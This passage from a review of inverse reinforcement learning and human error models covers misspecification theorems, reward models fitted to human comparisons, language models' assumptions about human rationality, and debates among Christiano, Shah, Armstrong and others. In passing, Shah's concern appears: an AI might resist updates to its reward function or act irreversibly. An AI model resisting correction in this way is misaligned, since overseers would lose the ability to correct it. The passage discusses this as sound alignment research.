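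Chan and colleagues also found that a biased agent can reveal more about its reward function than a rational one, if the AI observing it knows the bias. In a driving simulation, they gave the driver one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they rewarded speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the AI learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged normally when speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake when it mattered a lot. From this driver, the AI learned about as much as it would from narrowing the four reward functions down to two.

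These were all simulated agents. Chan and colleagues explain that they did not use people because checking an inference about a real person requires knowing what that person wants. The experimenters would have to work that out from the person's behaviour or answers, and if they were wrong about the person's biases, they would not find out.

### How much error is tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how behaviour can differ from the standard error models without making the inference fail. Suppose the inferred reward function only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model then works if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any inferior one and has some chance of taking every action. How they divide their remaining choices doesn't matter. The student who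 starts nine papers out of ten too late doesn't meet this condition, because they start late more often than on time.

A stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. The Boltzmann model meets this standard only if it is wrong about nothing except how random the person is. A model that assumes perfect optimality fails both standards if the person deviates from optimality at all.

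For most natural error models, the AI must also know exactly how heavily the person discounts the future and how the environment responds to actions. Any mistake about either removes the guarantee. But these results concern exact agreement. Skalse and Abate presumed that a small mistake would lead to a similar reward function, and left that case to later work.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied such near misses in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward function by its parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a particular place. They measure the error in the AI's model of a person by the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy. The divergence is zero when the two give every action the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. If someone chooses tea 80% of the time and the model predicts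 75%, the divergence is about 0.007.

The first result is discouraging. When actions are continuous, for any error model and any set of observations there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose reward function the AI gets badly wrong (Theorem 2). The squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

An example adapted from theirs shows how this can happen. A person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and the AI sees them choose 0.9. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, it infers that they like high settings. But perhaps they like low settings and have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a band a trillionth wide around 0.9. The quirk would affect only about one choice in a thousand, so the AI's model of this person is almost perfect, yet the quirk explains the one choice the AI saw.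 Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's oddities have to coincide exactly with the AI's data.

Their second result rules these cases out by assuming that policies are strongly *log-concave* in θ. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Under this condition (Theorem 3),

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[ D_KL( π*(·|s; θ*) ‖ π̃(·|s; θ*) ) ]

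The true parameters are θ*, the parameters the AI infers are θ̃, the person's real policy is π*, and the AI's model of that policy is π̃. The left side averages over the demonstrations the AI might see, and the right side averages over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.007, the expected squared error is at most 0.028, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

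That is encouraging for anyone trying to improve error models, but the theorem doesn't help them recognise an improvement. The right side compares the person with the model *given the true reward function*, which the AI is still trying to find. An observer can only check whether the model predicts behaviour under the inferred reward function, and a model that gets everything backwards can still predict that behaviour perfectly. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would single out one reward function if the AI had the correct error model, and they treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Their bound therefore doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns an AI that has no way to tell which error model is correct.

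Log-concavity can fail too, as Hong and colleagues show with a simple navigation problem. In their experiments, however, the reward error shrank along with the model error. In three gridworlds, an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal whose value the AI had to infer. The agents either underestimated their chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the AI had to infer where the landing pad was from the flights of agents that misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

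Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The AI's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as its error model changed in steps from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation, and no small error in the model led to a terrible estimate. This was an easy case, because the AI had to infer only one number and the experimenters had set the players' goal.

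### What recent methods assume

Boltzmann-style choice is still a common starting assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a more flexible way to recover rewards under this assumption, and also shows why a good fit is no evidence for it. Any policy that gives every action some chance fits the Boltzmann model perfectly if each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability. For somebody who takes tea 80% of the time and coffee 20%, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61. These rewards fit the choices however the person really decides. If the person does not choose in the Boltzmann way, the paper notes, the inferred reward "need not equal" their own.

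Assuming a simple error model can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes what its authors believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which researchers inferred people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. This fits Christiano's view that simple error models can work in narrow domains.

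Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a model of how people choose. For each demonstrator, somebody declares a number ε, the most reward that the demonstrator could be losing through imperfect behaviour. A reward function R remains a candidate only if, for every demonstrator,

(best possible total under R) − (demonstrator's total under R) ≤ ε

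Each new demonstrator can only reduce the set of candidate reward functions. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the ideal behaviour can be close to optimal under the reward functions that remain, even though nobody behaved ideally. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where a standard method that assumes Boltzmann-style choice has a fixed error, while the error of their own method can be made arbitrarily small.

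The guarantee holds only if the declared limits are true. A limit that is too low can exclude the right reward function, and it is hard to judge how far someone falls short of their goals without already knowing those goals. No limit can exclude a reward function that values everything equally, because all behaviour is equally good under it. Kim and colleagues need additional rules to handle it.

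### Language models and human comparisons

Boltzmann rationality is also built into a common way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to score new answers. Developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

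P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the score. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options. Random slips average out over enough comparisons, but mistakes that most people share do not. If four raters out of five prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns that the wrong answer is worth ln 4, or about 1.4, more. Training then pushes the language model towards confident wrong answers.

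Language models might supply a better error model, because their training data includes a great deal about human biases, but one study found that they overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10, for which people's choices were already known. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would do, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with picking the gamble that pays more on average, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people did.

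Liu and colleagues also had the models rank 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. Psychologists had already found that people interpret one another's choices as if they were rational, even though those choices often are not. A language model can therefore agree almost perfectly with human judges about what somebody wants while sharing their wrong error model, and the judges' approval would not reveal the problem.

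The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) also reports that AI systems overestimate how strategically sophisticated people are. Other recent studies examine how the models themselves choose. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models playing participants in business experiments made decisions closer to the optimum, on average, than people had. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. These two studies are only indirect evidence about the error models that language models apply to people, because a model that chooses rationally could still be good at predicting human mistakes.

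Models can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked twelve models to choose between standard and premium products. Like people, all of them chose the premium product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat instead of a routine errand. According to the theory they were testing, people do this because a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality. The models showed both changes in only 26% of cases. A model that gets people's purchases right may therefore still be wrong about how much they care about price.

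## How the argument affected the choice of research problems

Christiano meant the post partly as advice on what to work on. He wanted safety researchers to concentrate on what they would need to know to control AI but would not learn anyway by building it. Because he expected ordinary research to improve prediction, this criterion favours work on the model of human error.

Christiano advised people who study goal inference for AI control to pay particular attention to modelling human mistakes, and to the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one the AI learns from. He also wanted more theoretical work on this difficulty, which he hoped would suggest other practical approaches to AI control that researchers could then explore by experiment. Theory might have to come first because an experiment that only tested an assistant's predictions would not show whether it had understood the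 student's aims correctly.

The test depends on predicting what ordinary progress will produce. A company that sells calendar software has a commercial reason to learn that people underestimate how long things take. If enough companies have similar reasons, they will build some models of human error without help from safety researchers.

### What Christiano offered to fund

Two years after the post, *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017) offered independent researchers about $120,000 in total, typically at $10,000 a month. Christiano wanted projects that would advance alignment more than they advanced AI in general, which is much the same test. His list of twenty suggested topics included the easy goal inference problem. The list also appears in his undated document *AI alignment topics*.

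Two other topics on the list concern the same difficulty. In one, "sampling IRL problems", researchers would generate artificial agents with known values, so that a real human would look like another agent from the same collection. They could then test an inference method on the artificial agents before trusting it with people. Shah's simulated maze agents had known values, but nobody had reason to think that a human was a typical member of that group. To judge this, researchers would already need to know a good deal about how people make mistakes.

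"IRL over metacognition" means learning which ways of thinking people prefer, such as sleeping on a decision or consulting a friend. An AI might use those preferences to work out what people would decide if they thought for much longer or more clearly.

The funding call shows that Christiano still considered the problem worth paying for in 2017, but not that anyone began working on it. He named three recipients of earlier grants, who received $40,000 in total, but did not describe their projects.

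### Routes that try to avoid goal inference

In October 2018, Christiano (2018) began publishing *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence about an approach to alignment that does not start by inferring a person's goals. One of the ideas behind it is the *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The goal inference post does not mention approval-directed agents, so the post alone is not evidence that one led to the other.

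Suppose the graduate student is the overseer. If the student rates actions hastily, starting one month before the deadline will seem fine and starting two months before will seem too early, so the agent will recommend the late start. After thinking longer and reviewing a record of past papers, the student would probably rate the early start higher. But someone has to decide how long the student should think and what the student should read. That decision amounts to an error model, since it treats the hasty ratings as mistakes and the considered ones as reliable.

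Christiano worried that very long reflection might change an overseer's priorities or convince them that they were living in a simulation. He thought a few hours of reflection at a desk would be safer. He also expected approval-directed agents to fail less severely than agents with the wrong goal. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly, but it won't acquire resources for a goal that nobody holds. The approach still relies on an error model, but a mistake in that model may do less damage.

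*Narrow value learning* means learning what a person wants in a limited domain, or the subgoals they are pursuing, without a full account of their values. In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano gave the example of an AI that learns that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. He cited his earlier argument as a reason to doubt that anyone knew how to do ambitious value learning, even with unlimited computing power, and then defended the narrow approach. He argued that people have some fairly clear subgoals, such as staying in control of the AI systems they use and understanding the world better. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these while people took their time working out what they ultimately want.

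A narrow learner may also correct errors, but only those the person would recognise as errors. This is an error model too, though an undemanding one. It would let the assistant fix the student's schedule only if the student, shown the record, would admit to having underestimated the work. Christiano acknowledged that people will eventually want plans that go far beyond correcting simple errors. He still expected narrow value learning to make it much easier to control even superintelligent systems, but said that the relationship was not well understood.

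*Amplification* means improving on a person by giving them more time and help. In the iterated version, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to AI assistants. A new AI learns to imitate the whole team, the person then works with copies of the new AI, and the cycle repeats. This challenges Christiano's argument more directly, because the team may outperform the person even though nobody has labelled any of the person's behaviour as a mistake.

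But extra help doesn't remove every kind of mistake. A hundred copies of the student would all expect the paper to take about two weeks. The team needs something the student lacks, such as the record of past papers, and the student has to believe it. Christiano suggested in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* that an AI could use what it had learned about a person's short-term aims to remove errors from their deliberation. He presumed that such errors run counter to those aims, properly understood.

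That would be an error model for thinking, and it might well be easier to write than one for everything people do. Two people who disagree about whether the student should value sleep over deadlines may still agree that the student should decide when rested and with the records on the desk. They may disagree about whether a month with a persuasive adviser would improve the student's judgement or corrupt it. Choosing whose reflection to trust, and under what conditions, therefore still requires an error model. Christiano's funding list included two forms of this question: what an overseer would have to be like for an agent that maximises the overseer's evaluation to produce good outcomes, and which processes of deliberation people endorse.

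### What Shah concluded

Shah's *Value Learning* sequence is the clearest documented example of the argument's influence. In a comment under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah said he would argue that ambitious value learning was difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for". He planned to make this case by republishing other people's posts, which argued for that claim or weaker versions of it. Christiano's post supports one of the weaker versions. Christiano recommended more research on the problem, so the advice to aim elsewhere was Shah's.

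The non-profit BlueDot Impact later put Christiano's post on the reading list for its AI Safety Fundamentals course on alignment, and there is an audio edition for people taking the course. This is good evidence that newcomers to the field have read the argument, but not that it changed what any of them later studied.

Shah's own attempt to learn human biases is harder to classify. The resulting paper cites Christiano's post beside the impossibility theorem, but a citation does not show why a project began. In December 2020, Shah told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about alignment research, that it was his first research project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He said he had believed at the time that a superintelligent system would maximise some reward function, so the important thing was to give it the right one. Learning people's biases seemed to him a step towards that.

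By the end of 2018, Shah had become less optimistic about IRL, partly because of this research. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he placed his results between success and failure, "maybe more on the negative side". He thought people can infer one another's goals because they use their own minds as a stand-in for the other person's planner, and that they do worse when the other person thinks differently. He had noticed, for example, that people in the US often struggled to understand how Indians see family expectations.

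Shah expected that algorithms could one day match people at this, but he still did not want an AI to maximise the result far into the future. If people could copy themselves as software, for example, an AI that applied our present belief in equal votes would let one person make millions of copies and win every election. He warned that updating the reward function as people change might not help, because an AI might try to prevent the update or might already have done something irreversible. He preferred to build AIs that do what people mean at the moment and change along with them.

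Two years later, Shah told Filan he was fairly confident that relying only on learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He was "not at all convinced" that his bias-learning paper would matter for aligning very capable AI, although he thought such systems would have to account for human biases at some point. They discussed one of Christiano's examples, an AI that designs a city. Shah imagined that it would read about urban planning, survey the future residents, report its plans to the user and revise them if the user objected. He estimated that much less than a fifth of this work would resemble IRL. However, such an AI would depend heavily on the user's objections and would have to judge which of them rested on a misunderstanding.

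### Researchers who kept the ambitious aim

Armstrong drew a different lesson from his impossibility result. He wanted to make IRL work, so he set out to find the normative assumptions it lacked. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah listed Armstrong's posts among attempts to get around the theorem by looking at the internal structure of a person's planning. Armstrong's later research agenda starts with the partial preferences in people's mental models, such as a judgement that one imagined outcome would be better than another, and combines them into a single reward function, guided partly by what people want their own preferences to be. He wanted this function to be adequate and did not expect it to be perfect. Christiano had also asked only for a reasonable approximation, but Armstrong's change of direction followed from his own theorem rather than from Christiano's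 argument.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, has also kept working on the ambitious version. Steiner's *New year, new research agenda post* sketches a method for an AI with unlimited computing power. The AI would generate a huge number of models that predict a person's behaviour, each with its own account of the person's values, and score them by rules and labelled examples. It would then adjust the rules to fit how the person wants to be modelled. For instance, a model in which a smoker wants cigarettes may predict the smoker's behaviour very well. But if the smoker would rather the AI treated smoking as an addiction, the rules should change to favour models that do.

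The AI can only discover that wish by using the rules it started with, so one of the unsolved problems Steiner lists is which revealed preferences those rules should treat as biases. Both this question and the device of unlimited computing power are very close to Christiano's. But Steiner credits the method to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, so this too is better described as resemblance than as influence.

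### Training on judgements and written principles

By 2025, leading developers were not trying to infer a reward function from the way people live. Google DeepMind's plan for aligning very capable systems, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), starts with designers who already have a policy in mind, such as treating all users with equal courtesy and not simply echoing their beliefs.

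The plan describes several ways to train a model towards such a policy. Developers can fit a reward model to human comparisons, usually by assuming Boltzmann rationality, or fine-tune on a small set of carefully chosen demonstrations. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against written principles. In deliberative alignment, the model reasons about written safety rules as it works on a task. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic explains why it wants the behaviour it describes. It also tells Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other aims for now, because current models may have flawed values.

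Nothing in this record shows that Christiano's post led developers to these methods. Christiano was the first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, which Shah and colleagues cite, but his authorship is not evidence that the argument about mistakes prompted the work. Cost and convenience are enough to explain the choice, since developers can collect comparisons and write principles far more easily than they can record anyone's life.

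Written principles let developers state an error model in ordinary language. For example, people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. By writing a rule against flattery, developers instruct the model to treat that tendency as a mistake, so the rule acts as a normative assumption. But developers can only write rules about mistakes they have noticed.

For questions that people can't judge unaided, Shah and colleagues propose *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people to evaluate AI systems. They plan to concentrate on debate, where copies of a model show a judge the flaws in each other's answers. This is meant to reduce hard questions to ones that people can answer reliably. They acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest that researchers could model the bias and correct for it if it causes trouble in practice.

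Christiano had thought it reasonable to take much the same attitude and deal with the problem when it comes up, but he also thought researchers could do useful work on it in advance. Shah and colleagues have a practical reason to wait. They consider it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030, so they prefer measures that fit easily into existing training.

### Whether language models already understand human values

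Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made part of the alignment problem easier than some researchers expected. He directed the argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned that human values would be hard to specify. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a person wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a literal-minded genie throws her out of it. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

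Barnett claimed that GPT-4 could tell people which outcomes were good or bad almost as well as an average human. He thought people would soon be able to ask a model about any outcome and use its answers as an adequate reward function, though getting an AI to pursue that function would be a separate problem. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs never to understand them.

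This seriously challenges Christiano's forecast of what ordinary progress would leave unsolved. Training text contains many examples of people calling one another's choices mistakes. A language model that reads about the graduate student can name the planning fallacy and suggest an earlier start, without anyone having to write an error model by hand. Armstrong's optimistic case, in which an AI learns most of what it needs from psychology papers and novels, looks much more plausible than it did before language models could do this.

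But an average person's judgement includes common mistakes. GPT-4o, for example, shared people's tendency to treat one another's choices as rational. People's judgements also conflict on some questions, and a model can predict all of them without being able to identify which to correct. Some readers of the student's story will see the late nights as a lapse and others as a pleasure. Whoever picks the raters or writes the principles decides which reading the model will act on.

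Barnett anticipated the objection that human-level moral judgement is not good enough, and replied that it is unreasonable to demand more. He thought a more ideal account of human values, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, was worth hoping for but not necessary to avoid catastrophe. His answer is strongest where an AI only has to avoid outcomes that nearly everyone would recognise as terrible. Christiano, however, was asking about an AI that designs a city better than any available expert. The city's residents will want some things because they have misjudged the consequences, and a model that can report all their opinions accurately still needs a way to identify the mistaken ones.
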